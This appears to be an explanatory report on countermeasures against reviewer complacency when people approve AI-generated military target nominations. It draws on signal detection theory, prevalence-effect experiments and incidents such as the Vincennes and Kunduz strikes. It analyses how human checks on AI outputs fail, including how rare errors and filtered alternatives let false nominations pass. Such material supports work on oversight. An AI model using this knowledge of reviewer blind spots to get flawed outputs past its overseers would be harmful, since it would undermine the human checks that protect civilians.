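# Countermeasures against complacency in human review of AI targeting recommendations

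## How AI target nominations are reviewed and what has been proposed to keep reviewers checking

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to search imagery, communications and other data for things to attack. The software produces nominations, which are recommendations to treat a person, object or place as a target. A human reviewer must approve or reject each nomination before it goes forward, and much of the case for using such software in war depends on this review. The reviewer is there to stop false nominations, such as a civilian, a hospital or a friendly vehicle.

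Reviewers who see mostly correct nominations may stop checking them properly. Researchers have studied this problem among pilots, medical staff and airport screeners. Six countermeasures come from that research and from military writing: seeded false nominations, independent corroboration, displayed confidence and evidence, deliberate friction, reviewer rotation, and audits. Most of the evidence for them comes from airports, hospitals and laboratories, and it applies imperfectly to targeting. Unlike a screener, who can open a suspicious bag, a reviewer with doubts about a building usually cannot send someone to inspect it.

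### From sensor data to approval

Nominations arise at two points in the targeting process, which allow different amounts of checking. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and drawing up lists, executing the mission, and assessing the attack. In the second phase, software reportedly already nominates and ranks targets, for example by picking out people whose habits resemble those of existing suspects. Reviewers can, in principle, take their time over such a list. In the third phase, software helps crews select and track targets during the mission, and the reviewer may have minutes or less. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024)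 describes the human work in between as designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving, usually in a cycle that involves several people.

In Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), defence analyst Branko Ruzic follows an invented nomination through the third phase. Software merges radar, thermal and overhead imagery, flags a convoy in a city as hostile with 92 per cent confidence, and recommends an immediate attack. That single output combines judgements that analysts might otherwise make one at a time: what the vehicles are, whose they are, and what to do about them. Arthur Holland Michel discusses this merging in a study commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and published with the ICRC's own observations as *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. He argues that in the most integrated systems, the human role shrinks to approving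 or rejecting a proposed use of force.

Military interfaces often show the reviewer one confidence score and a matching recommendation, according to Ruzic. The reviewer can ask for the source imagery, the age of the sensor data, a second sensor, another intelligence cell's opinion, or more time. Small things influence whether reviewers ask. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, points out in *The Triage Trap* that approval becomes the default if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one.

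In the convoy scenario, the operators accept the recommendation and the strike is authorised. Just before weapon release, a separate intelligence cell, working over a delayed voice link, recognises allied troops in unmarked vehicles. The approval is a miss, meaning that a false nomination got through review. If the convoy had been hostile and the reviewer had turned the nomination down, the error would have been a false rejection.

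The reviewer also has to decide more than whether the software has recognised the object. A system may correctly detect an enemy soldier, but killing that soldier would be illegal if wounds or surrender had taken them out of the fight. Holland Michel also cites SKYNET, a US data-analysis system that gave a well-known journalist a high probability of belonging to al-Qaeda based on his location and phone use. More data of the same kind would not have corrected the mistake, because reporters do travel to such places and call such people. The ICRC insists that humans must make the legal determination, and that relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available information. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a false output from an advisory system does harm only if someone accepts it and acts on it. Safety therefore depends on whether users can challenge,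 correct or disregard what they see.

### Complacency, automation bias and algorithm aversion

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, usually after a run of correct outputs. A reviewer might open the source imagery for each of the first fifty nominations, find nothing wrong, and by the three-hundredth read only the score. Talbert reports a phrase from operations centres that reflects this habit, "The AI already checked that."

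Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong output. A reviewer makes an error of omission by approving a strike on a building because no protected-site warning appeared, without checking whether the software had a list of protected sites. Before the 2015 strike on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for example, operators had failed to load the no-strike list into the aircraft's guidance system, and Holland Michel, in his study for the ICRC, counts this among the causes of the misidentification.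 US operators of the Patriot air-defence system made an error of commission in Iraq in 2003 when they confirmed an engagement against an aircraft that the system had misclassified.

Kahn and colleagues use "automation bias" for both reduced vigilance and excessive trust, but it helps to separate the two. A complacent reviewer has stopped looking and needs a reason to look. A reminder to pay attention would do little for a reviewer with automation bias, who may have the contrary evidence on the screen and discount it.

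Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a person rejects or discounts good machine advice. A reviewer who once caught the software nominating an ambulance might turn down sound nominations for the rest of the week. False rejections can lead to deaths indirectly, when a missed target goes on to attack troops. They can also kill directly when the machine's advice is to hold fire. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew reported a descending military one. Kahn and colleagues class this as bias against the automation. The fit is loose, because the crew, under extreme stress, seem to have failed to take in the information rather than weighed and rejected it. The case still shows that more scepticism towards the machine does not reliably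 reduce civilian deaths.

### Why a more accurate system can make the remaining errors harder to catch

Reviewers become complacent partly because checking rarely finds an error when few nominations are false. Suppose a full check takes ten minutes and always exposes a false nomination. If one nomination in ten is false, the reviewer finds an error every 100 minutes on average. If one in a thousand is false, finding an error takes an average of 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours. A reviewer could work for a month, find nothing, and see all of that effort as wasted.

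Automation also reduces practice. Kahn and colleagues discuss Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off and the crew stalled the aircraft. Critics of the design worried that protective automation had left pilots with too few chances to fly in difficult conditions. The comparison is limited because recovering a stalled airliner and judging an image are different skills, but people still learn to recognise false nominations by encountering some.

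Developers can find and remove nominations that look silly, so the errors that remain are likely to be plausible ones. Ruzic, in Small Wars Journal, gives the example of a Soviet-era T-72 tank operated by coalition forces, which a model labels hostile with 89 per cent confidence because its signature matches the enemy tanks in the training data. That label would probably match the reviewer's expectations as well, and the ICRC warns that over-reliance is especially likely when an output fits what the user expected.

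Reviewer complacency is not a reason to prefer a less accurate system. In a hypothetical case, a system makes 1,000 nominations, 100 of them false, and an alert reviewer catches 80 of those, so 20 get through. A better system makes only 10 false nominations in 1,000, and a bored reviewer catches 3, so only 7 get through even though the reviewer contributes little. But if the commander uses the better system to process 5,000 nominations in the same time, 35 false ones get through at the same rates. Blanchard and Bruun warn of the same mechanism, in which speed exposes civilians to more attacks in a short period and to attacks that happen before better information arrives.

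The hypothetical catch rates also don't show whether the bored reviewer has become worse at telling false nominations from correct ones (lower sensitivity) or only less willing to reject any nomination (a shifted criterion). A countermeasure that fixes one problem won't necessarily fix the other.

### Six countermeasures and their military sponsors

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes references to automation bias in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States published in 2023, and in the rolling draft text of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. That group deals with weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. But Blanchard and Bruun found that, as of June 2025, no multilateral forum was dedicated to systems that only advise a human.

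The CSET study recommends qualification standards for users, consistent design, and regular review of organisations' policies on using autonomous systems. These recommendations are sensible but very general. The six countermeasures are closer to orders a commander could give, and military proposals match some of them much better than others.

Seeded false nominations are deliberate errors that a testing cell inserts into the queue. The cell records whether the reviewer rejects each one and withdraws them all before anything goes forward. Reviewers therefore see errors often enough to expect them and get prompt feedback on each. Airports use the same technique, called threat image projection (TIP), in which software inserts stored images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Ruzic makes a similar proposal in Small Wars Journal, calling for exercises in which AI offers "plausible but flawed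 recommendations". An exercise is a less demanding test than a live queue because participants know it is an exercise.

Independent corroboration requires a nomination to have support from a source or reviewer that does not depend on the system that made it. This helps because separate sources are seldom wrong in the same way, and the cell that saved the convoy is an example. The ICRC wants systems that "allow for output to be cross-checked against another source of information". Talbert wants to separate "find" from "engage", so that the person who locates a target is not the person who authorises the attack. He says US practice for fast-moving targets already reflects this, but concedes that it takes more manpower and time. His proposal separates people but leaves open whether their information is separate, and two officers reading the same fused picture can easily be misled by the same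 error in it.

For the third measure, interface designers display the system's confidence and evidence so that the reviewer can focus on where the system is weak. Ruzic proposes showing uncertainty bands around the score, when the sensors last updated, and which signatures remain unverified. His sample band is 92 per cent "with ±15% calibration error", which taken literally goes above 100 per cent and shows how awkward these numbers are to present. In a study for the ICRC, Holland Michel raises the deeper difficulty that uncertainty about an object's location and uncertainty about its speed have different measures, and no single figure conveys every kind. He also cites a US Air Force targeting algorithm whose supposed success rate of 90 per cent turned out to be nearer 25, so seeing its confidence would have misled a reviewer who trusted it.

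Talbert would hide the confidence score at first, but for a different reason, because a score seen early pulls the analyst's judgement towards it. His system would show the recommendation, wait for the analyst to record an initial judgement, and only then reveal the score. This is a form of deliberate friction called cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes the user think before accepting advice. He would also have the person authorising the strike state in one sentence "why this target meets criteria at this moment". The ICRC asks more broadly for "sufficient time and space" for deliberation, and points to tactical patience, the practice of slowing down before an attack, as a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

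Talbert acknowledges that crews under pressure will find workarounds, and that writing a required sentence can become a mere formality. He would also relax such steps in missile defence, where seconds decide survival. Kahn goes further and argues that adding a human to an automated process can itself raise the risk. Her example is the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies it better. The comparison fits target nomination poorly, because a flight computer doesn't have to decide who is a civilian. Her point applies better to reviewers who have so many steps to complete that they check nothing well.

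Supervisors can rotate reviewers by taking them off the queue on a schedule, or moving them between queues, before tiredness and habit set in. Kahn and colleagues mention fatigue among the conditions that influence reliance on automation, and Holland Michel observes that tired users are less likely to decide well, but neither proposes rotation.

Finally, auditors from outside the approval chain sample past decisions, compare them with what later became known, and report how often reviewers approved false nominations. Nobody would otherwise know this error rate, and the audits give reviewers a reason to expect scrutiny. Blanchard and Bruun list "audit trails" among the measures relevant to both autonomous weapons and advisory systems, and Ruzic demands logs that nobody can alter. Someone still has to read the logs and establish what the target actually was.

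The four measures that Ruzic labels "countermeasures" mostly address the model and its fielding rather than the reviewer. He wants red teams (testers who play the adversary) with authority to block deployment, simulations that include the unusual mix of vehicles found in real coalitions, contracts that require suppliers to document their training data, and clear authority to switch off a malfunctioning system in the field. These should reduce the number of false nominations. If they succeed, reviewers will encounter errors less often, which makes the six measures more necessary. Neither Ruzic nor Talbert reports a trial of any measure on people reviewing targets. They argue from accidents, scenarios and professional experience.

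### Options that never appear

All six measures improve how reviewers check the nominations they receive, but reviewers still cannot catch what the system does not show them.

Talbert distinguishes the "triage trap" from automation bias. In automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one by giving the machine's recommendation too much weight. In the triage trap, the system has already filtered out the competing hypotheses and shows one "best" target, so the commander can only approve or refuse it. Blanchard and Bruun similarly observe that software that ranks targets influences which ones the user sees.

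Talbert illustrates this with a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system was watching hotel camera feeds for members of the opposing team. One of them left by a side exit with head lowered and in a simple disguise, and the system ranked that feed below higher-confidence matches elsewhere. The system had not malfunctioned. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised an uneven gait only after another sensor suggested that the person had left. Talbert does not claim that the episode proves the pattern. It also involves a missed enemy, whereas the graver worry in targeting is a missed innocent explanation.

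A reviewer can always reject a nomination, but rejecting sensibly requires some idea of what else the target might be. If the software nominates a convoy and has discarded the feed that shows families climbing into the trucks, the reviewer has no reason to reject it. Seeding test cases would not help, since it tests only how reviewers respond to what is on the screen. Adding friction would give the reviewer more time with the same incomplete picture. Corroboration does better, provided that the second source has its own access to the scene.

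Talbert proposes doctrine that specifies when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or explicit uncertainty, even if doing so slows the process. However, armed forces buy these systems to filter information because analysts cannot look at everything. Someone would have to decide which alternatives to include, and a system required to show three hypotheses might add two that nobody would choose. Auditors could address part of the problem by sampling the feeds and candidate explanations that the software discarded, as well as the nominations that reviewers approved. Armed forces would need to keep the discarded material to make this possible.

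## What theory predicts about rare errors, second checks and review time

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions, measures a reviewer's sensitivity and criterion separately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems. With a few assumptions, the theory also roughly predicts how many misses a countermeasure should prevent, how many sound nominations it will cause reviewers to reject, and how much staff time it will take.

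### Sensitivity and criterion

In the theory, a signal is whatever the observer is looking for. In target review, the signal is a false nomination, and the reviewer responds to it by rejecting the nomination. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| False nomination | Hit | Miss |
| Correct nomination | False rejection | Correct approval |

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) applies the theory to autonomous weapons and treats a legitimate target as the signal. A wrongful attack is therefore a false alarm in that model but a miss in the table above, which uses the opposite signal.

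As *Beyond detection rate*, a recent primer, explains, the theory places all of the observer's evidence on a single scale. Here the scale is how wrong a nomination looks. False nominations tend to look more wrong than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer rejects everything above some cut-off. Let H be the share of false nominations that the reviewer rejects and F the share of correct nominations that the reviewer rejects. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

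d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them, and a positive value means reluctance to reject.

A reviewer who rejects 70 per cent of false nominations and 7 per cent of correct ones has a d' of 2.0 and a c of 0.48, since z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.07) is −1.48. If the reviewer then grows suspicious and rejects 93 per cent of false nominations and 30 per cent of correct ones, c falls to −0.48 but d' is still 2.0. The reviewer catches more errors but is no better at telling them apart from correct nominations.

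Simple accuracy scores can hide a reviewer's failure to catch errors. If 1 per cent of nominations are false, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99 per cent of the time, while the reviewer who catches 70 per cent of the errors but also rejects some valid nominations is right only 93 per cent of the time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on AI interfaces, that measures of accuracy and agreement with the machine can fail to show that a design has moved the user's decision threshold.

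The single scale fits targeting imperfectly, because a reviewer may be certain that an object is a lorry and have no idea who is sitting in it. Sensitivity also depends on more than the reviewer's skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes whether the relevant cues are accessible and timely from whether the person can notice them. If the software has discarded the revealing footage, even the most skilled reviewer has a d' close to zero for that nomination.

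### Why a rational reviewer rejects less when false nominations are rare

How readily a reviewer should reject depends on how common false nominations are and how much each kind of error costs. For any given impression, the likelihood ratio is how many times more often false nominations produce it than correct ones do. A reviewer who wants the lowest total cost should reject when this ratio exceeds

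β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a miss)

where p is the prevalence of false nominations. Douer and Meyer give the same formula with the signal reversed. In the bell-curve version, c equals ln(β)/d'.

As false nominations become rarer, the ideal reviewer misses a larger share of them, even with the same eyesight, effort and values. Suppose that d' is 2 and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false rejection. If 10 per cent of nominations are false, β is 0.45, and the ideal reviewer misses 8 per cent of false nominations and wrongly rejects 27 per cent of correct ones. If 1 per cent are false, β is about 5, misses rise to 42 per cent, and false rejections fall below 4 per cent. If 0.1 per cent are false, β is about 50 and misses rise to 83 per cent.

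A high miss rate therefore doesn't prove complacency. An armed force that finds a miss rate of 83 per cent unacceptable must think that a miss is worse than 20 false rejections, and it should tell its reviewers so. Otherwise they will have to guess the ratio, and they will probably guess badly if they are blamed for holding up strikes but never hear about the ones they should have held up.

Better software pushes the threshold up further. Suppose software examines 11,000 objects, of which 1,100 are legitimate targets, and nominates 990 of the targets and, by mistake, 10 of the 9,900 non-targets. Non-targets were 90 per cent of the objects examined but are only 1 per cent of those the reviewer sees. Douer and Meyer model how a person updates on the machine's classification, and they measure the human contribution as the share of uncertainty about the final decision that remains once that classification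 is known. In their calculations, this share falls below 20 per cent when the automation's sensitivity is more than double the person's. They assume a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is and has information uncorrelated with the machine's, and they ignore time. Real reviewers fall short of those conditions, but the model explains why a person who has only the machine's information, and is less able to tell targets from non-targets, has little to add.

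Experiments have mostly found that rarity shifts the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Observers were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare (a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations), while the change in sensitivity was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Small studies reported larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which seldom happens in targeting. In *You shall not pass*, where people checked identity cards, a task closer to target review, the share of fakes also affected the criterion but not sensitivity.

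Rare targets probably change more than the observer's criterion. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, calls criterion shifts an important piece of the effect, "though not the whole story". In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, rare targets led to more misses with no matching drop in false alarms, which a criterion shift alone can't easily explain. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading theory in which observers have one threshold for calling something a target and another for giving up the search. A reviewer who gives up early gathers less evidence and so loses sensitivity.

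Douer and Meyer use a formula for combining a person with a machine in which the square of the combined d' is the sum of the squares of the separate d' values, provided the pieces of evidence are independent. By this formula, a five-minute check consisting of four independent pieces of evidence, each with a d' of 1, has a d' of 2. A reviewer who looks at only one piece saves nearly four minutes, but if they still wrongly reject 7 per cent of correct nominations, the share of incorrect nominations they miss rises from 30 to 68 per cent.

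### Seeding a queue of 1,000 nominations

In a hypothetical queue of 1,000 nominations a day, 10 (1 per cent) are false. At five minutes each, reviewing the queue takes about 83 reviewer-hours. The miss rates in this example come from *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), in which volunteers missed 30 per cent of targets at 1 per cent prevalence, 16 per cent at 10 per cent, and 7 per cent at 50 per cent. These rates are only illustrative, and target reviewers might do much better or worse.

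At the 30 per cent miss rate, the reviewer would be expected to miss 3 of the 10 false nominations. If a testing cell adds 100 seeded false nominations, the reviewer sees 110 false nominations among 1,100, an apparent prevalence of 10 per cent. Expected misses among the original 10 fall from 3 to 1.6, and the extra checking takes about 8 hours. Raising the apparent prevalence to 50 per cent would require about 980 seeds. Expected misses would fall to 0.7, but total review time would nearly double to 165 hours.

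These figures leave out false rejections. If d' stays at 2 and only the criterion moves, a miss rate of 30 per cent goes with about 69 false rejections among the 990 correct nominations. With 100 seeds there would be about 156, and with 980 seeds about 297. The first 100 seeds therefore prevent 1.4 misses but add about 87 false rejections, or roughly 62 for each miss prevented. Going from 100 to 980 seeds adds about 157 for each further miss prevented. For a reviewer with a d' of 3, the first 100 seeds would add only about 11 per miss prevented, so seeding causes far fewer false rejections for each miss it prevents when reviewers are already better at telling correct nominations from incorrect ones.

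False rejections also create work. A bag rejected at an airport usually goes to a hand search, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019). A rejected nomination might go to another analyst for, say, 20 minutes. With 100 seeds, reviewers would reject about 88 more real nominations. Following these up would take about 29 hours, compared with 8 hours for checking the seeds. Follow-up can also do harm by causing delay. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that mistaking a harmless object for an explosive delays the response to the real one.

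A deeper objection to seeding is that, in theory, an instruction could shift the reviewer's criterion just as far. Raising apparent prevalence from 1 to 10 per cent lowers the apparent odds that a nomination is correct from 99:1 to 9:1, which divides β by 11. Telling reviewers to treat a miss as 11 times worse than before would do the same. If their criterion already suited the real queue, seeding would move it away from the best setting. So seeding makes sense where reviewers undervalue misses and instructions fail to change that, or where seeds keep reviewers looking and so protect their sensitivity. Reviewers must also be unable to recognise the seeds, or they can reject those and keep their old cut-off for everything else.

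*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared seeding with double reading, keeping the initial readers' workload the same. Participants, mostly undergraduates, searched noisy images for letters in one experiment and for blurred discs resembling tumours in the other. Under double reading, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. Under seeding, one person read each image, and added images with targets raised the share containing a target from 4 to 44 per cent. Seeding made participants more willing to report a target in both experiments, but it gave no convincing gain in d', a measure of how well they distinguished images with targets from those without. With the more realistic discs, false alarms nearly tripled, and Chen and Howe recommended against a clinical trial.

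Their timings suggest that the estimate of 8 hours for 100 seeds could be too low. When there were seeds in the letter experiment, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that no target was present, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. A similar slowdown would stretch a five-minute check to more than eight minutes. The difference did not appear in the other experiment, so the effect is far from certain.

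A countermeasure can also shift the criterion unintentionally. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The evidence exposing the error was always visible, and the models caught nearly every one. When a recommendation came with a longer account of the checks supposedly behind it, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58 to 96 per cent. Because the model was already catching the errors, rejecting more recommendations could hardly improve its detection. People may react differently to such accounts, and could well become more trusting, but anyone testing a new display for target reviewers should count false rejections as well as misses.

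The borrowed rates may also overstate how many errors reviewers would catch in the unseeded queue. The 10 false nominations could include a hospital, a journalist and a friendly convoy, and each type would appear much less than 1 per cent of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players found 92 per cent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. If reviewers behave similarly, a testing cell that seeds only friendly convoys may do little to help them notice a wrongly nominated hospital.

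### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers check every nomination separately and either can block it. Each misses 30 per cent of false nominations. If their errors are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of false nominations get past both. If they always miss the same ones, 30 per cent still get through, the same as with one reviewer.

The cases in between depend on the correlation of their errors. Let m be each reviewer's miss rate and r the correlation between one reviewer missing a false nomination and the other missing it. By the definition of correlation, r is the amount by which the double-miss rate exceeds m², divided by its largest possible excess, m(1 − m). Rearranging gives

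share missed by both = m² + r × m(1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 30 per cent of false nominations (m = 0.3) and their errors have correlation r, the share that both miss is 0.09 + 0.21r. It is as if the reviewers either both catch or both miss the error on a fraction r of false nominations, and err independently on the rest. With a correlation of 0.5, about 19.5 per cent get through. The second reviewer then catches only 35 per cent of what the first one misses, compared with 70 per cent if their errors were independent.

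The table compares seeding with double review, again assuming a d' of 2 for each reviewer. It uses the same correlation for false rejections as for misses and leaves out follow-up work.

| Arrangement | Expected misses (of 10) | Expected false rejections (of 990) | Reviewer-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 3.0 | 69 | 83 |
| One reviewer, 100 seeds | 1.6 | 156 | 92 |
| One reviewer, 980 seeds | 0.7 | 297 | 165 |
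| Two reviewers, independent errors | 0.9 | 134 | 167 |
| Two reviewers, correlation 0.5 | 1.95 | 102 | 167 |
| Two reviewers, fully shared errors | 3.0 | 69 | 167 |

A second reviewer reduces misses more than 100 seeds do only if the correlation is below one third, and takes about 75 more hours. But an independent second reviewer also improves discrimination, which a pure criterion shift cannot do. The pair reject 91 per cent of false nominations and 13.5 per cent of correct ones, equivalent to a single reviewer with a d' of about 2.4. In theory, they could reach 2.8 if they pooled all their evidence rather than just their verdicts.

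Two studies of visual search suggest that errors are least independent for hard targets, where independence would help most. In *Errors in visual search*, people missed clearly visible targets almost at random but tended to miss the harder ones repeatedly. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports one kind of double miss in 12.8 per cent of cases, when chance predicted 6.8 per cent. In both studies the same person saw a display more than once, so they don't measure agreement between two reviewers. Still, two careful people looking at the same image are likely to miss a plausible error such as the coalition-operated T-72, so a second reviewer may add less than corroboration from a separate source would.

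If the second reviewer sees only the nominations the first has approved, the pair save about 6 hours. But only about 3 of those 924 nominations, or 0.3 per cent, are false, and the theory predicts that this low prevalence will make the second reviewer even less inclined to reject.

The rule for combining verdicts is at least as important. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person and an AI system judging a case separately, with a second person breaking ties. The system has already called everything in a target queue a target, so the second person would see only what the first reviewer had rejected. If errors are independent, false rejections would fall from 69 to about 5, and overall accuracy would rise from 93 to 99 per cent. Expected misses would rise from 3 to 5.1, because it would now take two rejections to stop a false nomination, and a commander who looked only at accuracy would not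 see that increase.

### Reviewer-hours and delay

A countermeasure can add a lot of staff time but little delay, or the reverse. If two reviewers check a nomination at the same time, they double the reviewer-hours but add little delay. If the second starts after the first has finished, the hours are about the same, but each nomination that the first reviewer approves takes at least five minutes longer.

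Extra work can also cause delay indirectly by lengthening the queue. Suppose the 1,000 nominations arrive at random over 24 hours, four reviewers are always on duty, and checking times vary randomly around an average of five minutes. A standard queueing formula then gives an average wait of about 7 minutes before a check begins. Adding 100 seeds raises the workload by 10 per cent but increases the average wait to about 25 minutes, because the four reviewers are now busy nearly all the time. A fifth reviewer would cut the wait to about 2 minutes. Real nominations may arrive in bursts, which would make waits longer.

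Seeding takes up reviewers' time, but it delays nominations only when staffing is tight. Audits also take time, but they happen after the decision and so don't delay the nomination. Rotation requires more trained people and some time for handovers, but it needn't delay a nomination unless a reviewer leaves in the middle of a check.

Deliberate friction takes reviewer time and delays decisions. One extra minute per nomination adds about 17 reviewer-hours a day. More staff can keep that work from building up into a queue, but each decision still takes a minute longer, which could be a serious loss if the target will be in view for only four minutes. The benefit depends on how the reviewer uses the time. Five more minutes with independent evidence of the same quality would raise d' from 2 to about 2.8 and cut expected misses from 3 to 0.9 with no more false rejections, while five more minutes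 looking at the same image might not improve accuracy at all.

Displayed confidence and evidence take time to read, but they could also save time by letting reviewers shift time from clear cases to doubtful ones. That works only if the display reliably shows which cases are doubtful. Independent corroboration may need few reviewer-hours and still cause the longest delay, because the nomination has to wait for a drone, a satellite pass or an answer from another intelligence cell. Hiring more reviewers would not shorten that wait, although more drones or analysts might.

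Adding reviewers also doesn't make their errors independent. Suppose again that reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, so that on half of the false nominations they either all catch the error or all miss it. Two reviewers let through 19.5 per cent of false nominations, and three let through about 16 per cent. Adding more reviewers never brings the figure below 15 per cent unless some of them have different information.

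## Laboratory experiments on rare targets and seeded ones

The miss rates of 7 to 30 per cent in the seeding example come from a simple task. Wolfe and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of overlapping, see-through objects and asked whether any was a tool. When few pictures contained a tool, volunteers answered "no tool" much sooner, often in less time than people need on average to find one, although the rare tools were no harder to see than common ones. Psychologists call the resulting rise in misses the prevalence effect. Later studies tracked people's eyes, and Donnelly and colleagues report that searchers look at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare.

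A nomination on a target list, like these pictures, stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. Wolfe contrasts such images with the signals in older vigilance experiments, which appeared briefly and vanished. A live drone feed is closer to those signals. A bigger difference from target review is that the volunteers were looking for an object, whereas a target reviewer can often see the object clearly and has to judge whether the software is right about it. None of the experiments below uses an AI system's error as the rare event. The identity-card task mentioned earlier comes closest, because the observer there also has to decide whether to believe someone's claim.

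### Each kind of target has its own prevalence

Wolfe and colleagues also ran a version in which half the trials contained a target, but some kinds of target were much rarer than others. Volunteers missed 11 per cent of the common targets, 25 per cent of the rarer ones and 52 per cent of the very rare ones, so regularly finding common targets didn't keep them alert to the rare ones.

The same pattern appears on a much larger scale in the game mentioned earlier, a smartphone app called Airport Scanner in which players search X-rayed bags. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches and found a close logarithmic relationship (adjusted R² of 0.92) between how often an item appeared and how often players caught it. Each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. According to the Association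 for Psychological Science, 30 of the 78 illegal items had a frequency below 0.15 per cent. The players had nothing at stake, and some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise, so the exact rates probably don't transfer to professionals.

The mix of seeds in a target queue matters as well as the number. The 10 false nominations in the earlier queue of 1,000 might each be a different kind of error, one of them a friendly convoy. If the testing cell adds 100 seeds that are all friendly convoys, convoys make up 9 per cent of the queue and each of the other errors 0.09 per cent. If the cell instead spreads the 100 seeds evenly across the 10 kinds of error, each kind makes up 1 per cent, for the same number of reviewer-hours.

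It is harder to say how closely a seed has to resemble the real error. In 2007 Wolfe's group published *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, which covers seven experiments on possible ways to reduce such errors. In one, as Chen and Howe describe it, people looking for "any tool" found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared on 44 per cent of trials did not help people find a gun that appeared on 1 per cent. People can recognise tools as a category more or less at a glance, but not false nominations, since a wrongly listed hospital and a wrongly listed allied tank have nothing visible in common.

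Practice at spotting some items can fail to help with others, even within one category. The University of Illinois describes an experiment in which 16 volunteers became better at spotting knives in X-rayed luggage, but the gains didn't carry over to knives of a different size. The study was small and tested training rather than seeding, but it suggests that a library with one sort of mislabelled vehicle might not prepare reviewers for another.

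### Rarity without feedback

The prevalence effect may be weaker for target reviewers than for laboratory volunteers, because reviewers seldom get feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe several tasks in which the effect appeared only when people got feedback on their answers, including spotting mismatched faces and noticing road hazards. In a task of identifying abnormal blood cells, both novices and experts became reluctant to report rare cells only when they had feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead broadened a category as its members became rarer.

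The likely explanation is that people learn from feedback how rare the targets are. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Someone reviewing AI targeting recommendations could learn to expect few errors without such feedback, for instance from a briefing that the system is 99 per cent accurate, or from months in which nobody questions an approval. So the laboratory figures may overstate the effect of rarity on these reviewers, but it would be rash to assume that there is none.

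In a seeding programme, telling reviewers the answer after each seed gives them frequent evidence that errors exist, but sending them a confirmation after each correct approval would probably do harm.

Most of the volunteers in these experiments were students. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in how much rarity shifted the criterion, although their professionals were radiologists and airport screeners. Few experiments have tested prevalence below 1 per cent, where a good targeting system might well operate.

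### Warnings, delays and second looks

The easiest thing a commander can do is warn reviewers not to become complacent. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff told 20 young adults searching displays for tools that tools would generally be very rare and that they should resist automatic "no" answers. The ten who could not correct their answers still missed 31 per cent of the tools when 2 per cent of displays contained one, compared with 10 per cent when half did. Everyone got the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't solve the problem.

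The theoretical objection to seeding was that an instruction could move the criterion just as far. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* points to evidence that expectations formed from experience affect people's searching differently from expectations formed from instructions. Reviewers who repeatedly encounter errors may therefore behave differently from reviewers who have only been told that errors happen.

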